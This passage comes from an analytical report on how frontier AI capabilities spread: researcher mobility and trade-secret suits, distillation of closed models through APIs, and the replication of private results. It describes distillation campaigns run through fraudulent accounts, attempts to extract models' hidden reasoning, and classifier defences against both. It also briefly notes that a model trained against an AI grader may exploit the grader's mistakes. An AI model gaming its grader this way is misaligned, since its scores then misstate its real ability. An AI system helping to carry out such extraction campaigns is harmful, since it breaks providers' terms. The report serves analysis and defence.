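xAI then rewrote its complaint around a presentation that it said Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. (OpenAI had earlier denied that any such presentation took place.) This version was much more about know-how. As Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) relates, xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other late-stage training techniques, which Li understood. On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case again, this time without leave to amend it. Asking candidates about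 their past work is routine, she wrote, and a ruling for xAI could expose any employer that did so to liability. xAI gave notice of an appeal in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

Neither ruling settled whether anything from xAI ended up in OpenAI's models. But both leave employers a good deal of freedom, because an interviewer can learn something from a candidate who reveals no secret and never takes the job.

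Companies keep suing anyway, which lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute to fierce competition for engineers and the limited protection that other intellectual property law gives AI. OpenAI and Apple are now suing each other, although The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) describes a dispute about devices, not AI models.

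### How many people move, and where

The hiring ratios and growth rates below come from Zeki Data, a British company with the most recent figures. Nolan reports that Zeki used public information, compiled in August 2026, to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Zeki left out managers, executives and interns, and may undercount the rest. The share of recruits who stayed comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that used LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always keep accurate.

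| Developer | Hires for each departure | Average yearly staff growth since 2022 | Recruits still there after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not given | 64% (whole company) |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |

The hiring ratios overstate how loyal people are to a fast-growing company, because a company that hires enough people will have a high ratio even if many leave. Growth equals hires minus departures, so the two Zeki columns give a rough departure rate. If each company's growth and hiring ratio are for the same year, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of that year (152 ÷ 21) and OpenAI lost about 21 (97 ÷ 4.7). OpenAI's departure rate would then be about three times Anthropic's, a somewhat smaller gap than the nearly fourfold difference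 in their hiring ratios.

Many researchers who leave go to a direct rival. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. It thought part of this was unsurprising, because Anthropic was the fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving staff to recruit from.

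The largest measured flows of researchers run towards a company that presents itself as careful, which fits a little awkwardly with the argument that know-how leaks from careful developers to less careful ones. That company's appeal to researchers may also put some pressure on rivals to match its safety practices. But one well-placed leaver can be enough to pass an idea on, however many people the company hires. The number of people who leave is therefore a better guide to diffusion than net flows, and a fifth of Anthropic's recruits had gone within two years.

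Money can also draw researchers to a new employer quickly. In July 2025 Meta began a hiring spree for its new Superintelligence Labs, and *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports offers of up to hundreds of millions of dollars to researchers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and elsewhere. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, often made the offers himself. According to OODA Loop, Amodei refused to match them because he thought that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached. The sums reflect only what Meta expected these researchers to add.

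A developer that publishes less may also find it harder to keep its researchers. By April 2025 DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, so that competitors would not benefit from them. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the company's position in the job market worsened as its publication rules tightened, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have put off people who wanted to publish. It is hard to know how much the rules mattered, because staff also complained about a shift from open-ended science to products, and rivals were offering valuable shares.

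Much less is known about movement between American and Chinese developers. Fortune (2026) observed that Chinese laboratories do not compete for the same pool of people. In 2025, however, Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. SignalFire excluded DeepSeek from its comparison because the company was too new, and a few well-known cases are not enough to estimate a rate.

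### The founding of Anthropic

Some people who leave a developer start another one. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of OpenAI researchers left after a dispute with the company's leaders and said they wanted to put safety first.

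Anthropic's founders took a great deal of expertise with them from OpenAI. Amodei had led research there. Tom Brown was first author on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan was first author on OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. By December 2021 Anthropic had described its own language model with 52 billion parameters. Groups without former OpenAI staff also trained very large models that year, so the founders' experience was probably not essential for that. It may have mattered more for training with human feedback, since Anthropic was the only organisation besides OpenAI that Habryka knew had built a working system.

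The founders also took their concerns with them. Chris Olah, for example, had led work at OpenAI on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and he continued it at Anthropic. California's law made both kinds of transfer easier. A strict non-compete would have kept the expertise at OpenAI for a while, but would also have stopped worried employees from setting up a company on different terms.

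Critics say the founders sped up AI twice, first by helping to scale up GPT-3 and then by creating another competitor at the frontier. Defenders answer that if everyone who worried about AI refused to work at the frontier, the field would slow only slightly, and people who worried less would do the work. Both positions depend on what the founders would otherwise have done. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they would presumably have kept improving its models.

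The debate tends to neglect the company the researchers left. In the worked example with five developers, adding a newcomer with a 1% risk raises the chance of at least one catastrophe from 35.0% to 35.7%. If the newcomer's founders had been restraining their old employer, and its risk rises from 10% to 12% after they leave, the total becomes 37.1%. With these invented numbers, losing careful people from an existing developer adds about twice as much risk as the new developer does. Whether the departures made OpenAI less careful is a matter of opinion, and data on staff movement will not settle it.

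### How much does one move speed up the new employer?

The evidence on what researchers take with them is very weak. A clean test would need two similar developers, only one of which hired a particular person. Real developers hire many people at once while also buying more computing power. Ambitious researchers also prefer companies that are already improving, so a company's success can be a cause of its hiring as easily as a result of it.

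It is hard to tell how much a researcher takes to a new employer, as Noam Shazeer's career shows. He co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his start-up's team back, and in June 2026 he left again, this time for OpenAI, as Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) recounts. Google's Gemini models improved while he was one of their leaders, but rivals' models improved too, and nobody outside Google can say how much of Gemini's progress was due to him.

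Lawyers also struggle to tell whether a jump in capability came from stolen material or ordinary research because, as Beck Reed Riden points out, AI companies release more capable products all the time. Looking inside the model may not help, because its developers can't reliably trace an ability back to what produced it.

The nearest thing to a measurement of what people take with them comes from a case about self-driving cars. Former executives of WeRide allegedly copied its source code and founded a competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left, AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving abilities. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time, and in 2019 the court found this persuasive enough to support a preliminary injunction. But AllRide allegedly had the code as well as the people, so the case doesn't show what they could have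 done from memory.

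## What can a rival learn from a model it can only query?

Most frontier developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send a prompt and receive text while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A competitor can query the model this way and train its own model on the text, a technique called distillation. It can therefore gain from a rival's model without reading a paper, hiring the rival's staff or stealing a file.

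### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. The work has four steps.

1. **Choosing prompts.** The rival picks a skill, such as repairing faulty software, and prepares thousands of tasks that call for it.
2. **Collecting answers.** It sends the tasks to the teacher and stores the replies.
3. **Filtering.** Some answers are wrong, garbled or near-copies of others, and the rival discards them. A computer can check a sum or run a piece of code, but a person or another model has to judge an essay.
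4. **Training.** The student predicts each stored answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). Training adjusts its weights so that the teacher's next token becomes more probable.

Even a small collection of a model's answers can be worth making. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the teacher model answers a hard question once and the team can then reuse the answer many times.

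### What passes from teacher to student

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and "distillation" used to mean only training a student model to match all of a teacher model's probabilities, as Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", a teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and everything else 2%. A student trained on text gets only the word Canberra, and its penalty is −log q(Canberra), where q is the student's own probability for the word. A student trained on probabilities has the penalty −0.90 log q(Canberra) − 0.08 log q(Sydney) − …, which is smallest when its probabilities equal the teacher's. One example is enough to show that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Toronto. To learn that from text, a rival would have to ask the same question hundreds of times and count the answers.

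Rivals can't use the original distillation method on a closed model because, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, APIs don't supply the information it needs. A developer can still use the method to shrink its own models, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight teacher can use it with that model. But in the dispute between American and Chinese companies, "distillation" means training on text that another model generates.

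A student model can learn facts, tone, the layout of a good answer and the order in which to use tools from the teacher's text alone. But it learns only what the prompts elicit, and its developer gets none of the data, code or failed experiments behind the teacher. Lambert mentions many cases in which training on a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse, so a rival still has research to do after it has collected the answers.

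Written reasoning is more valuable than a bare answer, because it also shows the intermediate steps. DeepSeek demonstrated this when it released R1, by training smaller models on R1's worked answers. It used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or some 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) sets the students' scores beside their teacher's:

| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
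|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored about nine-tenths as high as R1 on AIME. The smallest scored little more than a third as high, and on the science questions, which have four options each, it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. So a rival needs a good base model of its own before training on a stronger model's outputs can help it much.

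R1's users can read its reasoning in full, but American developers mostly show a summary or nothing. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security tasks in which student models trained on the exact reasoning outperformed those trained on summaries. A rival can ask a model to write out the steps behind a finished answer, but those steps are a reconstruction and may differ from how the model reached the answer.

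A rival can also use the stronger model as a grader. The rival's own model attempts a task, the stronger model scores the attempt against a list of criteria, and the score becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, much like a reward model's score in RLHF. This transfers judgement about what a good answer looks like. Because the rival's model searches for its own answers, it might find solutions the grader would never have written, though it may also learn to exploit mistakes in the grader's scoring. Grading helps little with tasks far beyond the rival's model, because if every attempt fails and gets the same score, there is no better attempt to reinforce. The rival also has to keep querying throughout the training run, so losing access partway could disrupt it.

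### Anthropic's accusation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers without permission.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | What linked the accounts to the developer |
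|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers to politically sensitive questions | Request data traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

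MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, by far the most famous of the three, for about 1%. Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies confirmed that they had seen the same activity on their own systems. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions.

Distillation is hard to detect because a single request looks like ordinary work, such as a customer asking for a careful data analysis. The evidence of a campaign is a pattern across many accounts, such as a huge volume of similar requests that all exercise one valuable skill. Resellers make this pattern harder to see by mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

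Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A rival still has to filter the answers and train on them, which takes much longer than a day, but it doesn't have to wait for a paper or a new hire. This is awkward for a careful developer, because just selling a better model gives its competitors better training data.

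The counts come from Anthropic alone. SCSP, an American think tank that favours protecting the US lead, describes them in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* as allegations that nobody has independently verified. The report also includes a later, larger allegation by Anthropic, that operators affiliated with Alibaba were behind more than 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026. Lawfare noted that OpenAI and Google made similar accusations in February, and that Google's involved 100,000 queries to Gemini.

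Lambert guessed that each of the 16 million exchanges contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives 150–400 billion tokens of training data for Moonshot and MiniMax together. One stage of training for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used 20 billion tokens of example answers. He thought that Moonshot and MiniMax's data could meaningfully improve a model, while DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect on its next one. That seems right for a frontier model as a whole. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are nearly a fifth of the number of examples it used to teach R1's reasoning to its student models, so even the smallest campaign could have been useful for one narrow skill.

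### The agencies' advisory and the replies

The American government went considerably further than Anthropic. In September 2026 the security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They accepted distillation as a legitimate technique in general, but called it the "critical core" of these companies' AI development.

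Some of the agencies' dates are inconsistent. They listed American models that they said DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after the original R1. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those updates, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they gave.

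Their claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 resembled an accusation White House officials made in July, which a Moonshot employee had already disputed. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes the employee, Randy Xian, who pointed out that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Two weeks is too short to train a frontier model from scratch, so if Moonshot had no earlier access, most of K3's ability must have come from somewhere else. But Moonshot could have fitted a last round of training on Fable 5's answers into that time, so the dates weaken the accusation without disproving it. Other critics in Shen's article raised the more basic objection that a model's output has no copyright, so using it is not theft of intellectual property.

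A US official told Reuters that when American officials raised distillation at a private meeting in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side called it a standard technique. Chinese officials were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitment. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that the government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but does not instruct companies to distil American models. A more critical commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American campaign as an attempt to keep the competitive order aligned with American interests.

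The defence that everyone distils models is largely true. Frontier developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and American companies learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how the American developer Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the later training of its model Inkling. Moonshot had released K2.5 openly, so Thinking Machines didn't need false accounts. That difference matters for judging who has behaved badly, but it matters much less for the spread of capabilities, because a student model learns the same things from an answer however its developer got it.

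### How much of the followers' progress does it explain?

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese AI and identifies written reasoning as the most valuable output to obtain.

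The best independent estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. It asked whether distillation could make up for a large shortage of computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company now called Z.AI) combined. Epoch AI had three main pieces of evidence:

- R1's students reached their scores on the science questions with several times less initial training than they would otherwise have needed, and on MATH with many times less.
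- Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so six is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.
- People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model probably has several times fewer parameters.

These figures measure different things. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap "several times" but does not close it.

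If the guess is right and "several" means three, distillation would make a rival's computing three times as productive, and a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3. Because these effects multiply, it is natural to measure the gap in logarithms. Log 3 / log 10 is about 0.48, so distillation would offset nearly half of the disadvantage. The share would be 30% if "several" means two and 70% if it means five. Across that range, distillation could be the largest single factor and still be one of several factors, so the official and the two insiders may disagree less than they appear to. These percentages are shares of a disadvantage in computing power, not of everything that Chinese developers have achieved.

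Reinforcement learning is the main reason to expect a smaller effect. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written by an employee of Zyphra, an AI developer that itself distils from other models, argues that distilled examples mostly provide a "cold start", enough competence for a model to solve some problems by itself. The big gains come afterwards, when the model practises on problems with checkable answers. It has to practise on its own attempts, because another model's solutions don't show it how to recover from its own mistakes. DeepSeek had shown that even the cold start was optional by training a version for the R1 paper with reinforcement learning alone, which worked, though less efficiently. Developers who lost access to the models they distil from could also pay human experts to write examples, as American companies already do.

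This is a good argument that losing access would not stop Chinese developers. It doesn't show that they would keep the same pace, because the author also calls distillation vastly cheaper than hiring experts, and a rival with less money and fewer chips benefits most from that saving. It's also hard to find a model trained without any output from other models. Microsoft presented one model as learning to reason from scratch, but the author doubts that the company removed all AI-written reasoning from the training data, since so much of that writing is now on the internet.

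The timing is evidence against the strongest version of the accusation. On Epoch AI's index of performance across more than 50 tests, which SCSP reproduces, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by roughly 26 points in September 2023 and 3 points in January 2025. The agencies date the large campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of that narrowing came before the activity they describe. By November 2025, after a year in which the agencies believe the campaigns were fully under way, the gap had widened to about 9 points. This evidence is suggestive at best, because earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed and the gap might have widened further without the campaigns. SCSP also warns that the convergence doesn't establish a cause.

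Other tests have settled little. Epoch AI reasoned that a company able to learn from the frontier should need fewer experiments and could spend more of its computing on final training runs. It found that MiniMax fitted this pattern and Z.AI did not, and considered the evidence inconclusive. Researchers have also looked for signs in a model's answers that it learned from another model. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, by Lee, Zhou and colleagues, proposes a framework for measuring how far one model derives from others, and hobbyists compare the words that different models overuse. Such resemblances may reveal which model learned from which, but they can't show how much it gained, and a model can pick up another's habits just from text on the web.

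Almost everyone in this argument has something at stake. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, some of which charge much less, and it used the February report to argue for chip export controls it already supported. Officials who defend those controls have a reason to attribute Chinese success to copying. On the other side, Zyphra uses distillation itself. Lambert, who thinks distillation is not a crucial factor in the later training of Chinese models, has built open models with synthetic data from models his team did not own. These interests are a reason to give more weight to Epoch AI's moderate estimate than to the agencies' "critical core" claim, though they don't make anyone wrong.

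An average over all skills may also be the wrong measure. Epoch AI expects much bigger savings for a developer that wants only a narrow capability, and some narrow capabilities are dangerous. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accused Zhipu of distilling leading American models' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The White House had said in April that distilled models only appear to match the originals on selected tests. Lebovic's *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) found papers and patents in which military researchers, too, had trained Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

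Distillation could even help a rival overtake the developer whose model it learns from. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. A rival would find this harder, because it can use only what the developer chooses to sell.

### Defences and who pays for them

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, single out distillation among the ways in which Chinese developers draw on American technology, because its influence is plausibly significant and it looks comparatively fixable. In February Lambert had thought that fully restricting it was almost impossible. Since then the two largest American laboratories have reported considerable success, mainly by protecting written reasoning.

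In October 2026 Anthropic estimated that new methods had cut the data that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters reported a reduction of the same size in *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), with distillers extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. OpenAI had its own staff try to extract protected reasoning from its models. The attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. These are large improvements, but a company can count only the harvesting that it detects, and its staff can try only the attacks that they think of. Rivals can also still buy ordinary answers and train a student model on them.

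If the defences hold, they will be the best test so far of the central dispute, which is how much rivals depend on distillation. Developers that rely mainly on distillation should fall behind during 2027, while those that use it only for a cold start should be barely affected. New chip restrictions may make the result hard to interpret, since they would slow the same companies at the same time.

Hiding a model's reasoning does much of its harm to customers. O’Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them, because the reasoning often gives the first sign that an automated task is going wrong. Someone who can't see it may notice the problem only after the system has deleted something. Hiding reasoning from rivals therefore takes a safety tool away from everyone else, even though developers defend the practice partly on safety grounds.

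Filters also flag innocent requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives a false-positive rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that flag suspicious requests. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 wrongly flagged requests a day for a company that handled ten million innocent ones. Anthropic may charge for a blocked request even though the customer gets no answer. Stricter identity checks can also inconvenience legitimate users, and Anthropic has tightened them for students, start-ups and security researchers, whose programmes distillers had exploited most.

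The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, so that the data becomes less useful. Unlike an error message, a subtly worsened answer gives a customer no sign that something is wrong. The customers most likely to be suspected by mistake are those who send thousands of similar prompts about one capability. Outside researchers who test models for dangerous capabilities work this way, and an altered answer could lead them to report that a model is weaker than it is.

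## How quickly can others rebuild a result that was kept private?

Others might reach the same result as a developer that publishes nothing, loses no staff and sells no access to its best model. They can work towards the result once they hear of it, or find it independently because they are following the same leads. The time this takes limits how much a careful developer gains by getting there first.

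### What it is worth to know that something works

News of a success helps other developers avoid dead ends as they try to rebuild the result. It also gives them a reason to keep going when their own attempts fail, which may matter more.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team thinks there is a 50% chance that a new training method can work at all, and that if it can, each serious attempt has a 20% chance of success. The first attempt has a 10% chance. Five failures in a row are certain if the method can't work but only 33% likely if it can, so after five failures the team should lower its estimate from 50% to about 25%. The sixth attempt has about a 5% chance, and a sensible manager might well cancel the project. A team that has seen a rival's working product knows the method can work, so its sixth attempt has the same 20% chance as its first, and it will need five attempts on average.

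A product also gives followers a target. They can compare their own model's scores, speed and price with the product's, and drop any guess about how it works that doesn't produce similar results. They may still misunderstand the product, as many people did with OpenAI's first reasoning model.

### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's written reasoning, and published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI withheld the algorithm, the training data and the way it rewarded answers. It also hid the full reasoning from users, apart from a few samples.

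Other developers followed within months:

| Date | Release | Weeks after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview, as a chat service | 10 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, with open weights | 11 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1, with open weights, and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 | 19 |

OpenAI had released the full o1 on 5 December, less than seven weeks before R1. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 narrowly beat o1's 79.2% on AIME but fell about four points short of o1's 75.7% on the graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

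DeepSeek found that it could train a model to reason by rewarding correct final answers. In the version trained with reinforcement learning alone, accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Two popular theories among outsiders had wrongly held that o1 searched through a branching tree of possible steps, as game-playing programs do, or that OpenAI had trained a second model to grade every step of the reasoning. DeepSeek tried both methods, and they were the two failures it described in the R1 report. Moonshot used neither method for Kimi k1.5, and published its report on the same day as DeepSeek's. Two companies had therefore reached similar recipes about four months after the same hint, which suggests that a strong team could find the recipe fairly easily once it knew there was one.

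However, DeepSeek had a head start. It had published GRPO, the algorithm it used to train R1, seven months before o1-preview came out, and by December 2024 it had a strong base model in V3. It might still have built something like R1, but later, if it had never heard of o1. Distillation may also have helped with parts of the training, though rivals couldn't simply collect o1's reasoning because OpenAI hid it.

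The four months also leave out the time when OpenAI had the result and few people outside the company knew. In November 2023 the press reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which could solve school mathematics problems, and later reports linked it to o1. If Q* was the start of o1, OpenAI was about fourteen months ahead of R1, and nearly ten of those months came before o1's launch. On this reading, keeping the result private protected OpenAI's lead for longer than keeping the method secret did after the launch.

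### A near match and an exact copy

How long a replication takes depends on how exact it has to be. In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a protein-shape prediction contest by a very large margin. DeepMind outlined the design in a talk but didn't publish the details for months. David Baker's group at the University of Washington used ideas from the talk to build RoseTTAFold, a different system that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The group published it on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its own paper.

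DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's weights and the code for running it, but kept the training code private. A team led from Columbia University therefore wrote OpenFold, a version that anyone could train. In November 2022 the team reported that OpenFold, trained from scratch, matched the original's accuracy. This faithful reconstruction took sixteen months, working from a full paper, while the earlier near match took less than eight months, working from a talk. Scientists wanted the reconstruction so that they could study how the system learns and adapt it to new problems. A near match is enough for a less careful developer that only wants the capability.

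### Discoveries that nobody copied

The teams behind R1 and RoseTTAFold knew that somebody had already succeeded. Sometimes two groups reach a result without knowing this. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had been testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so anyone with a capable enough model could in principle find them.

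It is hard to tell how closely the two discoveries coincided, because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates, and it is unclear from their statement whether they found the same weaknesses. The companies also weren't fully independent, since they build similar models, hire from the same pool of people and run similar tests. But any other developer that reaches the same level of capability will probably share much of this background, which makes a third discovery more likely. The companies seem to expect one. They point out that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They do have an interest in this argument, because it justifies their decision to look for the weaknesses.

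From the statement, a hostile government also now knows that AI can find flaws in cryptography that people still rely on. It also knows it can skip the newer post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. The companies disclosed this anyway so that defenders would hurry. They are moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of over several years, as they had planned.

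Two cases from cryptography show how long a secret can last when outsiders get no hint. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised the encryption method now known as RSA. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman rediscovered it four years later. IBM knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and kept quiet about it. Eli Biham and Shamir published it around 1990, about sixteen years later. A frontier developer today should expect its secrets to last a much shorter time, since several large companies are working on the same problems and the commercial value of a result gives its owner a reason to launch it.

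### How far behind are the followers?

Individual cases are easy to cherry-pick, so measurements across many models are a better guide. But the measurements combine the effects of every way followers catch up, including distillation and published research, so they can't isolate replication.

Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which that model would have matched the best model in the world. The lag is the number of days since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as matching the best model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

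The 5% rule is generous to open models. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had scored 153.5, so by score alone Kimi was at least five months behind. But the margins of error overlap heavily, so Kimi might still count as level with Gemini under the 5% rule. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

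AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested how well GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in June 2026, could carry out cyberattacks. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with the leading American models on an aggregate measure of capability and found it eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes DeepSeek's own estimate of the gap from the company's technical paper.

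| Comparison | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability, January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber ability, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber ability, GLM-5.2 | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Chinese and American models, general ability, April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
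| DeepSeek V4 and the frontier | DeepSeek | 3–6 months |

The two kinds of comparison overlap a good deal, because the strongest open-weight models in these tests were Chinese. The estimates probably differ partly because they use different tests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. If so, a lag measured mostly on public tests will look too short. The AISI results also suggest that followers catch up on short tasks sooner than on long ones.

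It is less clear whether the lag is growing. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and was slightly longer in early 2026. AISI found the opposite trend in cyber ability, where a gap of six to ten months narrowed to four to seven. CFR thought in the spring that the American lead might be widening, as American companies use AI to speed up work on their next models. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls and the crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers. The published measurements don't yet show this.

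All these figures measure the time between releases, so if a careful developer holds a finished model back for three months, its real lead is three months longer than the measured one. Epoch AI gives this as another reason why its estimate may be too low. Even so, the figures give little reason to expect a careful developer to stay years ahead. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it judged the model significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models, but a less capable model can still be dangerous. By the end of October, Epoch AI had shown that the next version, GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

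### Why catching up gets cheaper

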